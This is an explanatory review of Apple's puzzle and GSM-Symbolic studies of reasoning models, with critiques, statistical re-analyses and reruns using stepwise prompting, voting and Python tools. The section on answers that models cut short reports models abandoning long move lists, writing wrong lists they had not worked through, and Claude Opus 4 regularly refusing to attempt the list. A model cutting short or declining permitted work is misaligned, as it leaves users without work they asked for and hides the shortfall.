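# Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking": critiques, replications and its use in debates about AI reasoning

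## What did Apple's two papers on AI reasoning measure?

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that AI models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer can solve simple puzzles at small sizes but fail completely once the puzzles grow large enough. Many readers took this as proof that AI cannot think, while critics blamed the test. By the middle of the month, Tech Brew had noted several rebuttals in *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025).

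Four of the six authors had made a related argument eight months earlier. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered the wording and numbers of school maths problems and found that scores fell. They suggested that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Developers turn it into a reasoning model by training it further, largely by rewarding correct answers. The resulting model writes a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI said its o1-preview model could "spend more time thinking through problems", as quoted by ITPro. Apple's researchers call these systems large reasoning models, or LRMs.

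### The puzzle experiments

Shojaee and colleagues wanted a test whose difficulty they could control. Published maths benchmarks do not allow that, and many of their questions are online, so they may be in a model's training data (researchers call this contamination). On MATH-500, a standard problem set, reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts did about equally well when both could write the same number of tokens. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning models did better, and their lead was larger on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The 2025 questions may have been harder and rewarded longer reasoning, or they may have been too new to be in the training data. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which favours the second explanation but does not settle the matter.

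The authors therefore turned to four puzzles, each of which grows with a number N.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and places it on another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The solver has to move the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the smaller disks on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, which works out to 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

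In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross from the left bank of a river to the right. Their boat holds at most k people and cannot travel empty. On either bank and in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, because agents fear rivals will poach their clients. Apple set k at 2 for two or three pairs and at 3 for more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

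In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers sit in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the two colours must swap sides. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges N stacked blocks into a given order, lifting only the top block of a stack, and the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

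Most of the experiments compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same underlying network. Shojaee and colleagues chose these models because they could read the reasoning text, which OpenAI hides. They also used OpenAI's o3-mini where they needed only the final score. For each puzzle size they collected 25 answers per model, and they let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

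The prompt asked for the complete list of moves in a fixed format. A simulator then ran the moves in order and checked each against the rules. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a Tower of Hanoi solution could pass even if it was longer than necessary. The simulator also recorded where the first error occurred and graded the trial solutions in the reasoning text. In November 2025 the authors revised the paper in reply to critics and dropped the largest Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, but kept their main findings.

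### What the puzzles showed

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat their reasoning counterparts and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On the largest, both kinds scored zero or close to it, which "The Illusion of Thinking" calls accuracy collapse. All five reasoning models that Apple tested collapsed, though at larger puzzle sizes than the ordinary models did.

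The size at which models failed varied widely between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, and models began to fail at around eight disks. The same model could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, and typically broke a rule by about the fourth of the 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. They therefore use N, the size of the puzzle, to follow a model within one puzzle and warn against ranking different puzzles by their number of moves. Even within Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes went wrong sooner on a larger puzzle, making an error before move 50 with twelve disks but getting past move 100 with ten.

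The reasoning text grew longer with puzzle size at first, then, surprisingly, shrank as models neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most answers were still well short of the token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. "The Illusion of Thinking" calls the token count "reasoning effort" and interprets its decline as a limit on how far such models can scale. But the count alone doesn't show whether a model no longer had a method for solving the puzzle or cut short a tedious list.

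The reasoning text also changed with puzzle size. In easy puzzles, Claude often wrote down a correct solution early and then kept trying wrong ones. In moderate puzzles, the correct solution tended to come late, after several failures. Beyond the collapse point, the simulator found no correct solution in the text.

In a further experiment, the authors put the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This points to execution, rather than finding the procedure, as the weak spot. For the revised paper, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and got the same result, but that algorithm is a weaker test of execution. It has the solver try every legal move and back out of dead ends, so the model still has to search, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm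 fixes each move in advance.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledge that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent real-world problems or ones that depend on knowledge. They also had little access to the inner workings of most of the models.

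Popular accounts went much further. Çelebi (2025) was headlined *Apple's quiet AI lab reveals how large models fake thinking*, a stronger claim that the title *The Illusion of Thinking* invited. But in the experiments, models succeeded below a threshold of difficulty and failed beyond it, and reasoning models beat ordinary ones across a middle range. Concluding from this that "AI can't think" would require some reason to believe that failure on a 255-move puzzle shows that success on a 31-move one is fake. *The Illusion of Thinking* raises "crucial questions" about the models' reasoning and carries over a hypothesis about pattern matching from the earlier study.

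### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant clause

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 school maths word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Many developers used it to advertise their models, which raised the worry that models had been trained on its test questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks. They set a permitted range for each blank and added conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. They tested 25 models on these problems, mostly small open ones but also OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt began with eight worked examples.

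Changing only the names moved the scores a little, while changing the numbers moved them more, usually downwards. Scores also varied among the 50 versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst versions was more than 12 percentage points for the model Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers then made the problems longer. One problem was to find the price of a phone call whose rate per minute drops after ten minutes, and the longer versions add a second drop and then a discount on large bills.

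Their best-known variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The scores below are percentages of problems solved, from the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues.

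| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers barely lowered the strongest models' accuracy, and o1-preview also handled the longer problems. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy, and worked examples with similar clauses did not fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

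Mirzadeh and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) had already criticized its statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They start with the variation among the 50 versions. If a model solves each problem with probability p, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)), or 4 points when p is 0.8. Scores from 72 to 88 would then be unremarkable, and chance alone could explain a gap of 12 or 15 points between the best and worst of 50 versions.

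Ivanova and her co-authors next tested whether each model did worse on the new problems than on the originals. Three of the 25 did, one did better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Two of those four significant results are affected by what looks like a copying error. Apple's results give Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version identical scores on the new problems, and do the same for the two versions of Llama3-8b. Taking the models together, Ivanova and her co-authors found weak evidence of a general decline. They also found that Apple's example template used larger numbers than the original problem (a total of 100 to 500 toys, where the original had 62), so arithmetic errors could explain some of the decline. When the irrelevant clause was added, however, the drop was significant for all 25 models.

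In an updated version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the declines on the new problems are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who has understood a problem will solve it again when only the names change, so chance variation of this kind is itself a sign that understanding is missing. This is a fair point about names but a weaker one about numbers, because a solver who understands the problem perfectly can still make an arithmetic mistake.

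In a larger re-analysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and compared their answers problem by problem, which is a more sensitive test. Performance changed significantly in eight of the 20. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Only two models showed a change for which they found no explanation except patterns learnt in training. They left out the irrelevant clauses and all newer models.

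### The later record

Other researchers have since tested the effect of irrelevant clauses, but without the GSM-NoOp problems, which Apple never released. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a reconstruction that tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 using 945 new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the clauses, accuracy dropped about as much as in Apple's tests. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant, and on those the drop was 0 to 2 points. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which might well change the total.

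So some of the original failures probably came from sensible readings of unclear questions. It is hard to say how many, because the filter was itself a language model and may have kept the clauses that language models find easy. When Claude Opus was the judge, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drop disappeared on that set too. And the kiwi problem is hardly ambiguous, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

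*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examines the same question using control clauses that contain the same number as the irrelevant clause but don't suggest a calculation. When models worked step by step, these control clauses lowered their scores by about 5 points, roughly half the drop caused by the misleading clauses. Filler without digits didn't lower scores. The presence of a stray number therefore explains part of the drop, and the suggestion that the number matters explains the rest.

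Results on other problem sets are mixed. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on Bengali school problems that included two irrelevant statements, though the test had only 60 problems. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bengali problems, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but still lost 14 to 20 points. Most of the open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) stayed accurate on short logical deductions with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt.

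Rewording can still lower scores. GPT-4.1 lost between 3% and 12% on the reworded GSM8K problems in *GSM-SEM* (2026), depending on how the researchers filtered the rewordings. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 kinds of distortion to AIME problems. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, and open models also fell sharply. The size of the drop now depends heavily on the model and the type of change, which makes it hard to defend a single claim about all language models.

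### How the two papers fit together

The two papers share four authors: Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. Both papers change one feature of a problem in a controlled way and measure the effect on the score. Shojaee and colleagues cite GSM-Symbolic when they ask whether reasoning models can generalise or rely on "different forms of pattern matching", and they use the same idea to explain the early failures in River Crossing.

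The two papers change different features of the problems, however. GSM-Symbolic mostly varies the wording and numbers in problems that take a handful of steps, and even its longest versions add only two clauses. *The Illusion of Thinking* keeps the rules and wording fixed and lengthens the solution, from 7 moves for three disks to 1,023 for ten. A model may therefore ignore irrelevant details in a word problem but lose its place in a long solution, or the reverse.

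## Did the test itself produce the collapse?

Within days of the paper's release, critics proposed explanations for the accuracy collapse that had little to do with reasoning. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out. Models sometimes cut long lists of moves short. And because one wrong move made the whole answer wrong, a small chance of error on each move could make failure nearly certain over a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues replied to most of these objections in an appendix to their revised paper.

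### A joke that readers took for a rebuttal

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the best-known statement of the objections, began as a joke. It argued in a few pages that Apple's results came from flaws in the experiments. Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. "C. Opus" was Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model that wrote at least part of the text.

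VentureBeat presented "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" as a new paper in the debate and stressed that an AI had co-written it. RCR Wireless, in *Anthropic fires back*, at first attributed the paper to Anthropic and later added a correction. The article also described the impossible puzzle as taking six people across a river in a three-person boat, but that puzzle can be solved, and the impossible ones have six pairs of people.

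Lawsen then explained in an essay that he had not meant the paper seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced a passage in which Lawsen says a researcher told him that they regularly review conference submissions of about this quality, so what he had intended as "obvious satire" looked to many readers like real work. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote. The Decoder reported that he called the paper's spread "kind of scary".

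Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called Opus and Lawsen's paper an "error-ridden joke" and complained that people were still sharing it as a real refutation. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, did not defend Apple's paper but found Opus and Lawsen's "also quite sloppy". In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he objected to its unsourced statements about how hard two of the puzzles are for a computer. A revised version corrected a serious mistake in the token count and removed Claude from the list of authors. The first version was already correct about River Crossing, however.

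### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, but the puzzle is impossible with that boat for six or more pairs. Opus and Lawsen cite an earlier mathematical paper for this, and Chan makes the same point.

Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only whole pairs. All the agents start on the left. The first crossing that brings agents to the right can bring at most three, which makes at most three whole pairs there. Someone must then row back. Unless all the agents return and undo the crossing, a whole pair has to go, which leaves at most two pairs on the right. Taking one pair over and bringing one back changes nothing, so all the remaining agents must eventually cross together, leaving their actors behind for the moment. The boat holds three, so at most three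 pairs can still be on the left, and the largest solvable puzzle has 2 + 3 = 5 pairs.

A boat that holds four people removes the obstacle. Two pairs can cross and one pair can return, so each round trip moves one more pair across.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, where the best boat capacity is four, and that this makes the puzzle "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". This understates the problem, because the dropped puzzles had no solution. But Shojaee and colleagues also reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

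The reply is sound. The unsolvable puzzles should not have counted against the models, but accuracy still collapses at the same point when they are removed. Opus and Lawsen also say that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but give no example of a model doing so.

Length cannot explain the failure at three pairs. In one passage Apple prints from Claude's reasoning, with only two pairs, Claude labels sending both actors across first as a violation. The move is legal because both agents stay behind.

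Critics say Claude does better at Tower of Hanoi because that puzzle has a fixed procedure, while River Crossing requires searching for a safe sequence. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the search is tiny with six people. Each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes at most 2^7 = 128 arrangements, compared with 3^8 = 6,561 for eight disks on three pegs. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure doesn't have to search at all. Still, 128 arrangements is a small number for a model that can use tens of thousands of tokens.

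Chan's own observations partly support Apple. The models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when Chan used its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". They sometimes gave the correct answer even when their reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that they remembered a published solution. Chan also notes that such solutions are easy to find online. Apple's suggestion that the puzzle is rare on the web therefore needs qualifying, because the models had probably seen it often, though not with actors and agents.

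### Token budgets

A model cannot write more than its token budget allows, and Tower of Hanoi solutions double in length with each added disk. An X user posting as Lisan al Gaib, quoted at length in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* (Mowshowitz, 2025), reran the puzzle with Apple's prompts and counted about 10 tokens per move. The table applies that count to the 64,000-token budget of the Claude and DeepSeek models.

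| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Budget available per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 251 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 63 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 16 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 8 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 2 |

These models were bound to fail from 13 disks upwards, because the full list of moves exceeds their token budget. Apple's original tests went up to 20 disks, which would take more than ten million tokens. But accuracy was already collapsing at eight disks, where the full list takes only 4% of the budget.

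Opus and Lawsen at first claimed that the budget explained the eight-disk failures too. They assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence again at every step, so that the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of moves:

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C

Here C is a fixed overhead. For eight disks the formula gives about 325,000 tokens, well over the limit. But Apple prompted the models for a single list, and DeepSeek-R1 solved some eight-disk puzzles within its 64,000 tokens. Opus and Lawsen also misread their own formula, which gives six disks as the largest solvable puzzle, while they report "7–8". The revised version uses 10 tokens per move, which raises the largest solvable puzzle to 12 or 13 disks.

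Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reply that the errors come far too early for the budget to be the cause. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically comes near move 40 of 255 (elsewhere in the paper they put it near move 50). With ten disks, it comes within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

This refutes the claim that the budget alone caused the collapse. The budget may still have affected the larger puzzles that Apple kept, because it covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Apple's prompt instructed the models to write the complete list of moves whenever they tried a solution in their reasoning, and again in the answer. For 12 disks, writing the list twice takes about 82,000 tokens, so a model that followed these instructions could not have finished.

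The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also quoted by Mowshowitz, argued more broadly that reasoning through a puzzle takes many more tokens than listing its solution. At ten disks, a model has 63 tokens per move and uses 10 of them for the final list, which leaves little room to write down where all the disks are after each move. At eight disks, it has about 250 tokens per move, which should be enough, so the failures there need another explanation.

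### Answers that models cut short

A model may also stop long before it reaches its limit. Opus and Lawsen quote an output from Lisan al Gaib's rerun, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Once Chan's repeat of the Tower of Hanoi test reached nine disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began writing that the task needed too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm, followed by an incorrect list of moves that it hadn't worked through. In Anthropic's chatbot app, Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the list.

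The software engineer Sean Goedecke found something similar in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (*The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, 2025). Given ten disks, the model calculated that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and looked for a shortcut without finding one. Even with fewer disks, it often wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be before it began. Goedecke concludes that beyond eight or nine disks the test stops measuring whether a model can follow the procedure and instead measures whether it can invent a way around it.

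Training is a plausible cause. The economist Kevin Bryan, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, compares the models to a person given five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper. That person will offer an approximation or a rule of thumb, and Bryan says that developers train reasoning models to do the same. Chan adds that the training tasks are mostly maths and coding problems, where carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps would be a poor strategy.

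All this fits the drop in reasoning length that Apple found surprising. In Lisan al Gaib's runs, token use peaked around nine to eleven disks, about where the models began declining the task. Chan thinks Apple's researchers would have noticed this if they had read more of the models' outputs.

Apple's appendix does not directly answer this objection. Its closest evidence is again the position of the first illegal move. A model that merely abandons its list partway may have written only legal moves, whereas Apple found illegal ones early on. But Chan's runs show that a model can cut its work short and still make an early illegal move, by skipping the working and then writing a list that soon goes wrong. Apple also found that, on puzzles beyond the collapse point, the ordinary models sometimes got further before their first error than the reasoning models did. That would make sense if the reasoning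 models were no longer using their reasoning to keep track of the disks.

The objection is therefore a good explanation of the shrinking reasoning text in Tower of Hanoi, and perhaps of much of the failure at nine disks and above. But it rests on a few informal reruns, and what a model writes about a task is weak evidence of why it fails. A model whose output describes a list as tedious might have got the list wrong anyway. Goedecke had read only DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and in a later note he accepted that the best counter-argument was that models failed much earlier on other puzzles, which didn't need as many steps. Models also collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves, and nobody has suggested that this is too many to write down.

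### Small errors that add up

Even a very accurate model will fail at a long enough task if it can't correct its mistakes. Suppose that it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single wrong token spoils the answer. The probability that an answer of T tokens is entirely correct is then

P(success) = p^T

Opus and Lawsen calculate the chance of success over 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a ten-disk solution. With a per-token accuracy of p = 0.9999, the model succeeds just under 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it succeeds less than 0.005% of the time. For the 2,550 tokens of an eight-disk solution, the rates are about 77% and 8%. A difference in accuracy too small to notice in a short answer can therefore determine whether a model passes on a long one.

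Opus and Lawsen mention the argument that small errors add up over many moves, but reject it because, they say, models can recognise their limits and adapt. Lisan al Gaib did make the argument, observing that a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time will still go wrong eventually. That is true, but such a model would solve the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle 66% of the time. For the argument to explain Apple's results, the models must be much less accurate than that.

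Language models normally pick each token partly by chance. In Apple's reply, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always take the token it rates most likely. It still collapsed on all four puzzles, and on two of them it collapsed at a smaller puzzle size. It failed at eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, where its accuracy had been 18.2% at the normal setting, and at four blocks in Blocks World, where it had been 44.1%.

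These runs show that unlucky random choices did not cause the collapse. Errors could still accumulate, because a model can also rate a wrong token most likely, and at temperature zero it will then choose that token every time. The formula applies to mistakes whatever their cause. Apple's second reply, that models also collapsed on River Crossing puzzles that take 11 moves and Checker Jumping puzzles that take 24, is stronger because small errors have much less room to add up in these shorter solutions.

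The Tower of Hanoi figures allow a rough check. If a model were equally likely to make an error at every move, a first error near move 40 would imply an error rate of about 1 in 40, or 2.5% per move. The model would then have a 0.975^31, or about 46%, chance of completing the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle. Using Apple's other figure, move 50, the chance would be about 53%. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, much more often than either estimate.

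The calculation also fails in the other direction. If "almost every time" means 95%, the error rate is about 0.17% per move, and a model with that rate would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. When it did fail, its first error would come near move 120 on average, not move 40 or 50. The input figures are approximate, and some describe Claude while others describe reasoning models in general, but the gap is too wide for rounding to explain.

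So a constant error rate per move cannot explain the collapse in Tower of Hanoi. The models made more errors per move on the larger puzzles, even near the start of the list. They may lose track of the position more easily when there are more disks, or they may stop working through the moves once the list looks too long, as Claude did in Chan's runs. Apple's data cannot separate these explanations, because every model had to produce the whole list in one answer.

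## What happened when researchers reran the puzzles under other conditions?

Apple required every model to write out the whole solution in a single answer, without outside software. Most reruns relaxed one of these conditions, by asking for a few moves at a time or letting the model write and run a program. Later studies tried newer models on new puzzles.

### Asking for fewer moves at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a Tower of Hanoi position and asked for a fixed number of moves towards the solution, then sent a fresh request from the position the model had reached. This stepwise prompting keeps each answer short, however many moves the whole puzzle takes. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

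Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, roughly where Apple's models had failed. As in Apple's tests, the number of tokens per request rose with puzzle size, then fell once the puzzle became too hard. This counts against the view that models were only cutting short a tedious list, because no single request required a long one.

In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns to propose the next few moves. They did worse and began to struggle with the four-disk puzzle, which takes only 15 moves. In most trials they broke no rules but moved disks back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal.

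Dellibarda Varela and colleagues never asked Gemini for a whole Tower of Hanoi solution at once, so they cannot tell whether the smaller steps helped. They instead compared Gemini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, whose scores they estimated from Apple's plots. Restarting also adds a difficulty, because a model that starts from the middle of a solution has to work out the rest of the plan from the arrangement of the disks, whereas a model writing the full list can keep following the plan it started with.

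Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed that difficulty. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, for one move per request. Each prompt gave the current position, the previous move and a rule that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

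It also relied on voting. For each move, the researchers collected answers until one was ahead of every other by a margin of m votes. Suppose that a single answer is correct with probability p, that errors are independent and that there is only one wrong alternative. The vote then picks the right move with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

The model's error rate on answers of normal length was around 1 in 1,000. At that rate, using a single answer per move would leave almost no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as the researchers did, raises it to 99.9%.

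Errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept reading a list of disks from the wrong end, and so tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of its peg. Meyerson and colleagues also threw away badly formatted answers and any that reached 750 tokens, since about one in ten of the very long answers was wrong.

Voting was essential for 20 disks but matters much less at the sizes where accuracy collapsed in Apple's tests. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no voting, a model would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time. Apple found that DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time.

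The error rate per move also barely changed as the number of disks grew, whereas in Apple's tests it rose on larger puzzles. Extra disks therefore do not seem to make a single move much harder when the prompt states the position and the rule. It is more likely that models lose track of the position over a long answer, or stop tracking it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and prompts differ.

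The experiment tests only execution, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. People chose the algorithm and divided the task into steps. Apple's researchers had also supplied an algorithm, but it did not help their models, so much of the gain probably came from restating the position before every move.

Models also have trouble with execution outside Tower of Hanoi. According to Meyerson and colleagues, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that models fail at long tasks even when they have a correct plan to follow. Because errors accumulate, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693.

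### River Crossing with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also reran River Crossing, using only combinations of pair count and boat size that have a solution. With a boat that held four, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. They say this reverses Apple's result, and they attribute the earlier failures to the unsolvable puzzles.

But a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross and one pair returns each time, so partners always stay together and nobody can break the rule. With 100 pairs, 98 round trips leave two pairs, which cross together, for a total of 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. Once a model has found this pattern, it only has to repeat it with new numbers.

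Such a shuttle isn't possible with a boat for three, and with that boat Gemini had trouble with four pairs and even more with five. Apple used the same boat for these puzzles, so the rerun confirms that River Crossing can be hard for a reasoning model even when a solution exists. Under the solvability condition that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give, groups of more than five pairs have no solution with that boat, which contradicts their suggestion that five pairs are hardest because larger groups have more possible solutions.

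The 100-pair result shows that Gemini could write nearly 200 correct moves in one answer when the pattern was regular, so length alone probably does not explain its failures on short stretches of Tower of Hanoi. Gemini also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple used for two and three pairs. Apple did not test Gemini, so some of the difference from Apple's results may be due to the model.

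### Letting the models write programs

Opus and Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua function that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, but give no counts and admit that they ran too few trials. Using 15 disks also adds little difficulty, because the same short program works for any number of disks. The test does show that models which cannot list all 32,767 moves can write a procedure that generates them.

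Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested all four of Apple's puzzles with tools. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with their non-reasoning counterparts. Each model made five attempts at each of six sizes, from N = 3 to N = 13. In one condition, the model wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it. The table gives the number of successes out of five for the DeepSeek models at N = 9.

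| Puzzle | V3 alone | R1 alone | V3 with Python | R1 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Blocks World | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

With Python, each model scored the same on a given puzzle at all six sizes, as one would expect if a program works either for every size or for none.

Song and colleagues' River Crossing scores are not credible as they stand. They say that they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make the puzzles with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs impossible, yet they report that DeepSeek-R1 solved each one 80% of the time. Either the boat was larger than they say or their checker accepted illegal crossings.

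The Checker Jumping scores are odd too. All four models failed every attempt, with or without tools, even with three checkers of each colour. That version has only 140 possible arrangements, so a simple program that tries every legal move would solve it. Song and colleagues conclude that models still cannot solve some reasoning tasks even with tools, but a fault in the prompt or the scoring program could also explain these scores.

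Two other conditions help explain why Python made such a difference to Tower of Hanoi. In one, the models wrote code but had to work through it themselves instead of running it. In the other, they could pause up to five times, save notes on a scratchpad and continue. No model solved the nine-disk puzzle in either condition. The scratchpad did help with Blocks World, where DeepSeek-R1 solved the 9- and 11-block puzzles four times out of five, up from zero.

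In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) call the difference that tools make an "agentic gap". They argue that the models can reason, but that Apple's test gave them no way to act on their reasoning. The researchers, who work at the drug company Pfizer, tried River Crossing in ChatGPT. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, solved puzzles with up to five pairs. They usually used a program that searches outwards from the starting position one crossing at a time.

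With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are too many arrangements to search this way. GPT-4o settled on a faulty method, ran it and presented an invalid solution. Although o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, the model simulated it, found the error and switched to moving people in pairs, which works. Khan and colleagues treat this as evidence of a higher form of reasoning in which a model evaluates and revises its own strategy.

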